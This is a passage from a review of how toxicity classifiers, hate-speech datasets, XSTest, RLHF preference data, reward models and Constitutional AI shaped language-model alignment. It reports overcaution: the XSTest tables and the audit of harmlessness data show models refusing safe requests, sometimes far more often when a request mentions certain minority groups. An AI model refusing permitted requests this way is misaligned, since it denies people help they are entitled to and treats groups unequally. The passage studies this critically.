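Perspective's scores are also easy to misread. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. On that dataset, a score of 0.9 would mean odds of 9 to 1 that a comment is toxic. If only 1% of the texts in another collection are toxic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, and the odds for a text that scores 0.9 are

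9 × (1 / 99) ≈ 0.09

This is a probability of about 8%, assuming the classifier separates toxic from harmless texts equally well in both collections. Even with a threshold of 0.9, most of the texts it removed from this collection would be harmless.

### Side effects of detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind measured how filtering training data affects a model. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents above various Perspective scores. The last two columns give the probability that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

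| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | After a toxic opening | After a harmless opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Filtering worked, but the strictest filter discarded 78% of C4, even though only 0.6% of the documents had a score of 0.5 or more. The model trained on the remaining text predicted text only about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on the unfiltered collection.

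Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic on average. But when strongly detoxified models produced text that Perspective still scored above 0.75, the raters usually found it harmless. With the strictest filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". This partly follows from the odds calculation, since false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged text as real toxicity becomes rarer.

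To test for dialect bias, researchers often use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

*n* is the number of words or word fragments, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model assigned to each one based on those before it. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely words. The losses Welbl and colleagues report for their unfiltered model correspond to a perplexity of about 252 on tweets in African American English and 118 on white-aligned tweets. Filtering worsened predictions for both, but more for African American English.

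*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. All four used toxicity-labeled comments released by Jigsaw as training data. The dialect comparison used tweets in African American English and equivalent versions in white-aligned English, so a difference in subject matter can't easily explain the results.

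One method adjusts GPT-2 as it generates text, to steer it away from text that a toxicity classifier flags as toxic. This raised GPT-2's perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. With another method, whose strength the team could vary, that ratio rose to almost 400 at the strongest setting. That setting is extreme, and the team used a much weaker one in its main comparison.

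Crowd workers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's. Every detoxified model was worse at staying on topic when the opening was in African American English. Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, partly because crowd workers misjudge the dialect and partly because many toxic comments are aimed at minorities. They did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels, so it's unclear how much each cause contributed. They had already removed the more ambiguous comments, which between 10% and 50% of annotators called toxic, but the bias remained.

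Some of the apparent bias can come from the measuring tool. When Welbl and colleagues gave their most strictly filtered model prompts in the two dialects, Perspective classified continuations as toxic more often for African American English (0.22 against 0.14). Human raters found little toxicity in either (average scores of 0.02 and 0.04). A developer who filters and evaluates with the same classifier can't detect this kind of error, because it affects both steps.

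Filtering can also make a model less useful in general. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models on differently selected text. When they removed documents with a Perspective score above 0.3, 61% of C4 remained and question answering became 2.7% worse on average. Losing data probably doesn't fully explain the decline, because a filter for well-written text that kept 73% of C4 improved question answering by 1.2%. Toxicity filtering also made models worse at recognising toxicity. The models that did best at that task were trained on data from which the researchers had removed the *least* toxic documents.

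It is less certain how often companies filtered released models with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues write that Google and DeepMind report doing so, but they cite only the experiments by Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues, neither of which shows that a company used this filter for a product. Of the 17 well-known models that Longpre and colleagues list, four had a toxicity filter, and only one of those filters, for Google's dialogue model LaMDA, was a trained classifier. Google's T5 used a list of bad words.

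Dialect bias can also enter through preference data, even without a toxicity classifier, because the people who compare answers may misread the dialect too. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English than on white mainstream English. Sap co-wrote this paper, the GPT-2 study and the 2019 experiment on hate speech labels.

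### Written rules and unconfirmed links

OpenAI also built its own moderation classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes categories that include hateful content, harassment, violence and self-harm. Hate speech researchers used similar categories, but any company that moderates text would need them, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI trained this classifier on the older public datasets.

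In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI researchers turned a written content policy into a reward. They started from the instructions a company might give human annotators. For a request the model should refuse, an answer might score 7 if it briefly apologises and declines, lose a point for each flaw such as judgmental language, and score 1 if it contains forbidden content. The researchers broke such rules into simple statements that are true or false of an answer, and fitted a reward function that uses only those statements. They combined it with a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

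OpenAI wants rules specific enough that "different annotators will produce the same judgements". This is prescriptive annotation, an approach also found in hate speech research. It lets people read a rule against judgmental refusals and object to it, which they can't do with a toxicity score. OpenAI may not have taken the approach from hate speech research, since anyone who enforces a policy would want consistent labels.

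Several other suspected links remain unconfirmed, though not disproved:

- Instruction-tuning collections rewrite existing datasets as tasks with written instructions, so that a model learns to follow instructions in general. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, assembled more than 1,600 tasks. Hate speech and ethics datasets would fit easily into such a collection, but its size alone doesn't establish that it contains them.
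- Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, released 161,443 messages with 461,292 quality ratings, mostly as training material for open chatbots. A link between its label categories and earlier toxicity datasets is plausible but unconfirmed.
- Delphi may have guided game-playing agents and helped to label data for safer dialogue. The reuse that is documented, in choosing story sentences and supplying situations for Kaleido, was largely the work of the group that built it.

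Even if the first link were confirmed, it might not have mattered much for chatbots. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on two other collections of this type, FLAN and T0, and labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the resulting models' answers 78% and 79% of the time. The researchers said this was because such collections favour tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. A few hate speech tasks among hundreds of others would probably have had little effect on how a chatbot discusses morality.

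### From HateCheck to XSTest

The procedure that most clearly moved into alignment is a way of testing for superficial judgments. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests whether hate speech classifiers understand sentences or merely react to words. Its 29 kinds of test were based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as "I hate immigrants", and eleven contain harmless ones that look similar, such as "I love immigrants".

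The team kept only tests with clear answers and left out humour, because whether a joke is hateful often depends on the reader's values. Five annotators judged each sentence and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93. As with ETHICS, the agreement is high partly because of which cases the researchers chose to include.

Perspective identified every direct threat against a protected group, but correctly classified only 4% of harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as "No [group] deserves to die". It correctly classified 28% of reclaimed slurs and 16% of sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. A filter or reward based on the tool could therefore discourage a model from arguing against hatred.

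Three years later, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. It contains 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by changing as few words as possible.

| | HateCheck | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Hate speech classifiers | Chatbots |
| Harmful example | "I hate immigrants" | A request to kill a person |
| Harmless look-alike | "I love immigrants" | A request to kill a Python process (a running program) |
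| Mistake it looks for | Calling harmless text hateful, or missing hate | Refusing a safe request, or complying with an unsafe one |
| Size | 3,728 sentences | 450 requests |

The unsafe requests matter because without them, a chatbot that never refuses would get a perfect score. The table below gives results for several models from 2023. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and Llama 2's original one emphasised safety.

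| Model | Safe requests fully refused | Safe requests partly refused | Unsafe requests fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 requests that used a violent phrase in an explicitly safe setting, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word like "kill" whatever the sentence means. They suspect that the word appeared mostly in unsafe requests during safety training, but couldn't check because Llama 2's training data is not public. Meta removed the system prompt in response to this and other criticism.

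There is direct evidence that HateCheck influenced XSTest. The XSTest paper credits HateCheck's use of contrasting examples, and Röttger and Bertie Vidgen worked on both. Zeerak Waseem, who worked on HateCheck, and Dirk Hovy, who worked on XSTest, had labelled tweets together in 2016. On lexical overfitting, the XSTest paper also cites a 2020 study of hate speech classifiers co-written by Morteza Dehghani, one of the psychologists who worked on the moral foundations tweets. This last link is only a citation, though, and the testing method has other sources. HateCheck adapted functional testing from software engineering, and contrasting examples were already used elsewhere in language processing.

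*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes XSTest in its safety category. Training a chatbot with a reward model that scores needless refusals above helpful answers would encourage such refusals, so testing the reward model can catch the problem earlier.

### What was still in use in 2025 and 2026

Developers were still filtering training text for toxicity in 2025. For *Apertus* (2025), an openly documented multilingual model, they trained a separate toxicity classifier for each language and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. The Chinese classifier's training data included comments from SWSR, an existing labelled corpus. Removing the same share from every language avoids deleting far more text in one just because its scores run higher. This is a real risk, since Perspective rates German as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. But a fixed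 share doesn't protect a dialect within a language, because a classifier that misreads the dialect may still place harmless text in the top 5%.

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing data to train models after pretraining, uses Detoxify. In its example settings, it accepts text that scores below 0.1 and rejects text above 0.5, and a language model can review anything in between. The review could correct some of Detoxify's mistakes, but harmless text that scores above 0.5 is never reviewed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters and guardrails, also draws on the older work, citing the 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues and the GPT-2 study by Xu and colleagues.

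XSTest also remains in use, for example in *CourtGuard* (2026), a framework for applying changing safety policies to language models. These open projects show that some of the older datasets and classifiers are still used, but they don't show what the companies behind the leading closed models use, or what those companies list in their system cards (the safety reports published with a model).

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still compare old results with new ones. They have also asked Jigsaw to publish its annotation guidelines and past versions of the model. Without this material, outsiders can measure how often Perspective flagged African American English but can't tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the comments they read.

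## How developers collect and use preference data

Perspective's annotation guidelines remain unpublished, but in 2022 two AI companies described in detail how they had collected people's judgments of chatbot answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* covers the data OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) covers Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Both companies trained reward models on people's choices between answers, but they chose and instructed those people very differently.

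### Choosing the annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. An appendix describes how its researchers screened candidates:

1. The researchers labelled a set of requests and answers as sensitive or not, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Sensitive text was anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example by being toxic, sexual, judgmental or political.
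2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates stated which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about.

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third, though they treated these as soft cutoffs. OpenAI therefore selected labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers about sensitive speech.

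A test like this is reasonable, since a labeller who overlooks a threat can't do the job. The fourth criterion also shows that OpenAI wanted a team with varied knowledge, which it couldn't legally get by hiring on demographics. But Sap and colleagues had found in 2021 that people's ratings of racist posts depend partly on their beliefs. A careful candidate with different views could therefore fail the first test, as a careless one could. OpenAI didn't measure candidates' beliefs, so it's unclear how often this happened.

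OpenAI had already used its researchers' judgments as a standard in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The researchers sent Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. They acknowledged that many comparisons had no clear right answer and that agreement was low.

Anthropic mostly recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the early data, so Bai and colleagues reviewed only their work, mainly by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. The researchers later gave priority tasks to a group of about 30 workers, half of them from Upwork. They did not filter workers for agreement, because they expected people who wrote well to be good judges of answers.

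The evidence for that expectation is weak. When Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's conversations, the workers' performance as reviewers did not match the quality of their own conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics also tended to get lower agreement scores. This is a good reason not to filter for agreement, since a filter would have removed some of these workers.

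| | InstructGPT | Helpful and Harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 contractors | About 30 regular workers and a larger occasional group |
| Main basis for choosing them | Agreement with researchers, and written answers | Quality of their conversations |
| Source of the requests | Mostly OpenAI's customers | The annotators |
| Task | Rank four to nine answers | Choose between two answers at each turn |
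| Reported agreement | 73% between labellers | 63% between workers and researchers |
| Replies to background surveys | 19 | 143 |
| Comparisons released | None | About 160,000 |

### Why Anthropic left "harmful" undefined

OpenAI first asked its labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group or contained violent content. Labellers also recorded whether an answer "expresses moral judgment". This tag resembles the moral and non-moral labels in the Twitter corpus, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the labellers' rankings of answers.

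In its guidelines for the final evaluation, OpenAI defined harm as physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage to property, the environment or important institutions. It told labellers to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, but they could favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, it told them to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

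However, the labellers had put helpfulness first when they produced InstructGPT's training data, the opposite of the priority its developers used to evaluate the model. The researchers thought that teaching a model when to refuse raised difficult questions, which they left for later work.

Anthropic collected preference data on helpfulness and harmfulness separately. In the first task, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the second, they tried to make the model behave badly and chose the more harmful answer. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues considered harm a complex and subjective concept, so they did not define "harmful" for the workers (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022).

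Bai and colleagues gave further reasons. They wanted to test a training method rather than prescribe values, and they thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are hard to turn into rules. They also hoped that a large and varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller set they had checked carefully. They thought researchers alone should not decide how AI systems behave, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a preference dataset.

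This is close to what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation, but Anthropic gave its workers some rules. It told them that lying isn't helpful and that the assistant should be polite and never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour. In a later message to its regular workers, it suggested treating factual errors about important matters as harmful. The label "more harmful" can therefore reflect a worker's own moral view, Anthropic's advice or both, and the data don't show which.

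Leaving the word undefined also gave a small group a lot of influence. Ganguli and colleagues had 324 people attack the models, but about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Their judgments may have been sensible, but a "wisdom of the crowd" argument is weaker when so few people produce most of the data.

### Agreement and annotators' backgrounds

OpenAI's screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group, hired from the same companies without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening evidently wasn't necessary for high agreement, although the two groups may have judged answers of different difficulty.

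Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed on 63% of about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues called this poor, but suspected the comparisons were harder than average. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of very roughly 0.26 and 0.45. Because the two projects compared different groups, the rates can't be used to rank them. Neither rate measures how much of the disagreement was moral.

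OpenAI also tested how well one group's preferences predicted another's by dividing its labellers into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The labellers evidently had similar preferences, which is less surprising if they had all passed the same screening. The result is weak evidence about the preferences of people who would have failed it.

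The companies published little about who the annotators were. Nineteen of OpenAI's labellers answered a voluntary survey, and the largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Of the 115 occasional Anthropic workers who replied, 82% were white and none were under 25. Neither company published anything about its annotators' political or moral beliefs.

Anthropic's survey was also anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not link workers' backgrounds to the work they did, as Sap and colleagues had linked raters' beliefs to their hate speech ratings. But Anthropic released the data, so outsiders could audit the workers' choices.

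The OpenAI researchers acknowledged how little their labellers represented humanity. They added that their own instructions and the customers who wrote the requests also shaped the data. OpenAI had drawn many of those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards those employees' networks. To save money, OpenAI also had most comparisons labelled by only one person each, which hid most disagreements. The researchers suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the preferences of labellers from that group might deserve more weight.

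### What a reward model keeps of disagreement

Both companies' reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. OpenAI set the zero point so that answers written by its labellers scored 0 on average. A high score therefore means that people would tend to choose that answer over others, but all the answers could still be bad.

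Suppose people make 100 comparisons of the same two answers, and 70 favour A. The model fits best when its predicted probability equals the observed share, 0.7. Solving the formula for the difference gives

score A − score B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The 70 votes could come about in very different ways.

| Who made the 100 comparisons | Data used for training | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who waver, each choosing A seven times out of ten | 70 for A, 30 for B | 0.85 |
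| Seven people who always choose A and three who always choose B | 70 for A, 30 for B | 0.85 |
| Either group, after a majority vote | A only | No finite value |

In the first case everyone is undecided, while in the second two groups have firm and opposite views. The gap is the same in both because the formula uses only the totals. To tell the cases apart, developers would need to record who made each choice and use a model that takes this into account.

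A majority vote would discard the 30% of labels that didn't favour A. Every remaining label would favour A, so a larger gap between the two scores would always fit the labels better, and the gap would keep growing until developers stopped the training or something else limited it. Training on the individual choices therefore preserves more of the disagreement than the majority labels in the moral foundations corpora did. But OpenAI usually had one labeller per comparison, so its reward model could learn about disagreement only from conflicting choices on similar requests and answers.

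Anthropic's filtering could also make people seem more decided than they were. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Suppose 40 people strongly prefer A, 10 strongly prefer B, and 50 are nearly indifferent and split evenly between the two. A gets 65% of all the choices but 80% of the strong ones, so dropping the weak preferences raises the fitted gap between A and B from 0.62 to 1.39.

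The next training step can remove most of the disagreement that the reward model has kept. In RLHF, the language model gets a higher reward for high-scoring answers, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If it was equally likely to give A or B at the start, and training optimised these two terms perfectly, the odds of A would become

odds of A to B = exp((score A − score B) / β)

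where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the model would give A 70% of the time, matching the annotators. OpenAI used β = 0.02, which would make the odds greater than 10¹⁸ to 1. Real training stops far short of this optimum, and OpenAI's final models had an additional training term, so InstructGPT was not nearly that extreme. But the pressure is towards always giving the majority's answer, even though the reward model has correctly learned that 30% of people prefer the other one.

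### A history without much moral psychology

The comparison method has roots outside moral psychology. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, begin with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised people to weigh how good or bad an outcome is together with how probable it is. Jeremy Bentham later argued that pleasures and pains could be measured, and Frank Ramsey applied such ideas quantitatively in 1931. In the 1950s and 1960s, Richard Bellman and control engineers developed ways to choose a series of actions that earns the highest total reward.

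Psychology appears in this history mainly through research on conditioning. The terms "reward" and "reinforcement" come from the study of how animals learn, associated with Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner. That research did not examine how people make moral judgments.

This ancestry helps explain why RLHF first appeared in work on robots and video games. Reinforcement learning works best when the goal is well defined, such as winning a game or minimizing energy use. But human preferences change over time, and people have preferences about their preferences, as when a smoker wishes not to want a cigarette. Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF inherited the assumption that a single number can represent what people want.

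They also quote a 2018 proposal for learning rewards from people, which describes its approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". If a method works with any set of preferences, its developers can build it without a theory of moral judgment, but they still have to decide whose preferences to use.

Lambert and colleagues connect influential ideas but don't establish what the people who built RLHF had read. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) offer more systematic evidence in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*. They reviewed 72 papers that used human feedback to train language systems. Twenty-two of these, from 2014 to 2019, predated the use of large language models, and none of the 22 sought alignment with human values. Most concerned translation and dialogue, for example how to preserve an author's personality in translation. Few collected feedback directly from people,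 and many simulated it by comparing a system's output with existing human translations or other reference texts.

Kirk and colleagues' count leaves out nine papers that predicted people's preferences and values from social media, the work most like moral sentiment classification. It also leaves out research on games. The count shows that the people training language systems mostly had other goals, but it can't rule out that some of them knew the moral psychology.

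The two lines of work overlapped after 2019. The later papers in Kirk and colleagues' survey include Social Chemistry and Delphi alongside InstructGPT and Anthropic's data. Bai and colleagues cite Delphi and say their research benefited from public datasets, including ETHICS. Researchers also moved between the fields. Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen and Paul Röttger worked on both the survey and XSTest, and Vidgen and Röttger had earlier studied hate speech annotation.

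But by then developers already had their method. Researchers at OpenAI say they followed its earlier work on continuing and summarising text, which built on the experiments with robots and games. The order of events suggests that developers added moral aims to an existing technique. Moral psychology may have influenced what they asked annotators to consider, but there is little sign that it supplied the comparisons or the formula.

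### From human comparisons to written principles

Detailed accounts like those from 2022 soon became rare. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six model families from five companies to answer ten questions about the models' goals and data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published substantial information about their early models, but much less about later ones. For half the families, the documents didn't establish who had chosen the goals. Of the five companies, only Anthropic had released preference data for the models surveyed.

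Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but while these were still coming in, it began training its reward models on public datasets, including the data Anthropic had released. The choices of Anthropic's small workforce therefore helped train another company's model. Meta reused this data directly, but it came from another alignment project rather than from moral psychology.

Companies have also replaced much of the human data with text and judgments from models. Meta reported that models generated most of its post-training data for Llama 3. Chalkidis suggests that this shift partly explains the lack of information about annotators, along with commercial secrecy and a greater focus on new capabilities. Anthropic states in its reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4 that data workers still choose between model answers, but it describes these workers in less detail than it did in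 2022.

A well-known way to replace human comparisons is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022:

1. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution.
2. A language model answers provocative requests, criticises its answers using one of the principles, and rewrites them. Developers train it on the rewritten answers.
3. The model compares pairs of new answers and chooses the one that better follows a principle.
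4. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

In the original experiments, people supplied the comparisons for helpfulness and the model supplied those for harmlessness. Anthropic said the method's advantage was that it made values explicit instead of leaving them implicit in human feedback. Claude's 2023 constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives. Delphi's developers had used the same declaration to test for bias, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic borrowed the idea from them, because the declaration is such an obvious source.

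Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. It explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and relies mostly on Claude's judgment, with a small number of absolute prohibitions. According to Anthropic, Claude also uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI first published a comparable document, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI also trains reasoning models to consider written safety policies before they answer.

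People can read written principles and object to them, whereas nobody could inspect what 50 red-teamers meant by "harmful" and propose changes. Röttger and colleagues saw the same advantage in prescriptive annotation. But applying a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" still depends on what the model counts as harm. If the constitution doesn't define harm, the model relies on what it learned earlier from human writing and, in many cases, from human preferences.

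The same problem affects models that grade safety tests. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attempts to make language models produce harmful answers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many took their criteria from an existing dataset, classifier or grading prompt. These papers concern evaluation rather than training, but they show how someone's earlier judgment can become a default that later researchers don't examine.

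### Human judgment behind a model grader

A model grader's choices mean something different from human preference data, even when the two look alike. If 70 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the other 30 prefer B, and researchers can ask them why. If a grader gives A a probability of 0.7, the remaining 0.3 is the model's uncertainty, and no group of people necessarily prefers B. Models could learn to estimate how people's opinions divide, but Ni and colleagues found that models from early 2025 often did this poorly for hate speech.

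Human moral judgment still enters the process when people write the principles, check samples of the grader's work or produce the text the grader learned from. Writing the principles gives the most influence to the fewest people. A developer who adds one sentence to a constitution can affect millions of comparisons made by a model, whereas each of Anthropic's workers in 2022 could affect only the comparisons they labelled.

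A larger group can help write the principles. Chalkidis describes an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults contributed to a constitution that researchers then used to train a model. This model showed less social bias on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and it responded more readily on contentious topics. However, the participants judged general principles, so a model still determined how they applied to each pair of answers.

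## Audits and consistency tests of preference data

Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless data in 2022, and developers have since trained more than 200 models on it. Several groups have examined this and other preference data, asking questions that hate speech researchers had already asked about their own labels, such as why annotators disagree and what a label records.

### Choosing between two bad answers

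In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the harmlessness part of the data. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled about 4,200 more, a random tenth of the conversations that workers had preferred as less harmful. Of these, 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the model failed, for example by repeating the request or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful.

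The task explains much of this. Workers saw two answers and marked the more harmful one. If a worker asked how to burgle a house and got a detailed plan and a vague one, the worker would mark the detailed plan as more harmful. The vague plan would then enter the data as the preferred "harmless" answer, although nobody thought it harmless. Gibberish would also be recorded as preferred if the other answer were a plan.

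A reward model can still learn something true from a pair in which a vague plan beats a detailed one, since the vague plan probably does less harm. But the pair doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to give. The model could learn that from pairs in which a proper refusal beats a vague plan, but fewer than one in eight of the preferred answers were acceptable.

Chehbouni and colleagues labelled the conversations themselves, each only once, so other readers might distinguish "unhelpful" from "acceptable" differently. The workers gave Anthropic the relative judgments it had asked for, so the result doesn't mean that they did a bad job. The problem arises when a later developer treats "less harmful" as "harmless".

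### What models learned from the harmlessness data

The same team trained three older models that had little or no previous safety training. Each model learned from three versions of the data: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered dataset that excluded conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim". The list of terms came from a 2018 study of toxicity classifiers led by Lucas Dixon, who had also worked on the Wikipedia comments.

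The models trained only on helpfulness refused at most 1.4% of the requests in XSTest, whether safe or unsafe. The table shows how often the other models refused.

| Model | Full data, safe requests | Full data, unsafe requests | Filtered data, safe requests | Filtered data, unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34% | 61% | 23% | 49% |
| Pythia | 16% | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| OPT | 26% | 63% | 21% | 59% |

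The harmlessness data made the models refuse more unsafe requests, as Anthropic intended, but also many safe ones. GPT-2 also learned to imitate the failed answers. After training on the full data, it used "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone, and some of these outputs only apologised for not understanding. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have counted some confused answers as cautious refusals.

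Refusals also depended on which group a request mentioned. The team took XSTest's questions about discrimination and swapped in each of the 50 identity terms. GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness conversations, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness ones. A model can therefore learn to associate some groups with harm, much as Waseem and Hovy's classifier relied on fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim".

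Filtering out the identity terms reduced needless refusals for GPT-2 and OPT but not for Pythia. The reductions support this explanation, but all three models also refused fewer unsafe requests, so some of the improvement may come from having less safety data rather than from breaking the association.

To see how others had used the dataset, the team reviewed 100 papers that cite it, chosen by Google Scholar's relevance ranking. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to compare training methods or cited it as background. Half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe, whereas Bai and colleagues had described it as a possible limitation of their data. Some of the conflict is real, since instructions for killing someone help the person who asks but endanger someone else. But refusing a harmless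 question about Hispanic people makes nobody safer, and better data could prevent such refusals.

### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice can also hide that people like both answers. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be given as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore let people accept as many answers as they wanted. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions, with three answers and three judges per prompt.

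At least two answers won majority support on 79% of the prompts, so a method that keeps one winner per prompt would discard the others. Chua and colleagues argue that the discarded answers reflect legitimate cultural, regional or practical perspectives, and the participants' written reasons support this in some cases. On whether a private company should use Malay, for example, two of three judges accepted an answer about national identity, and all three accepted a more pragmatic one.

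The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. The figure shows that people found most answers tolerable, but not that they held coherent rival views. Someone can also accept two answers and still think one is clearly better, and a reward model has to learn that preference. The study's firmer contribution is its question format, which can distinguish "both are fine" from "both are bad", as Anthropic's choice between two answers could not.

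### The values and disagreements in the data

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which values preference data contain. Their method resembles the one used for the moral foundations corpora. Five annotators labelled each of 6,501 Anthropic conversations with one of seven values, and the team then trained RoBERTa, the language model Mformer is built on, to label the rest. But they took their categories from a review of journals in philosophy, ethics and the social study of technology, not from moral psychology. After several rounds of discussion about how to apply the categories, the annotators agreed closely on a trial set of 200 conversations (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85).

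They then ran the classifier on three datasets. WebGPT Comparisons contains answers that OpenAI had people compare. Alpaca GPT-4 contains instructions with answers written by GPT-4, but no human choices.

| Value | Anthropic, preferred | Anthropic, rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Information seeking | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
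| Justice and rights | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

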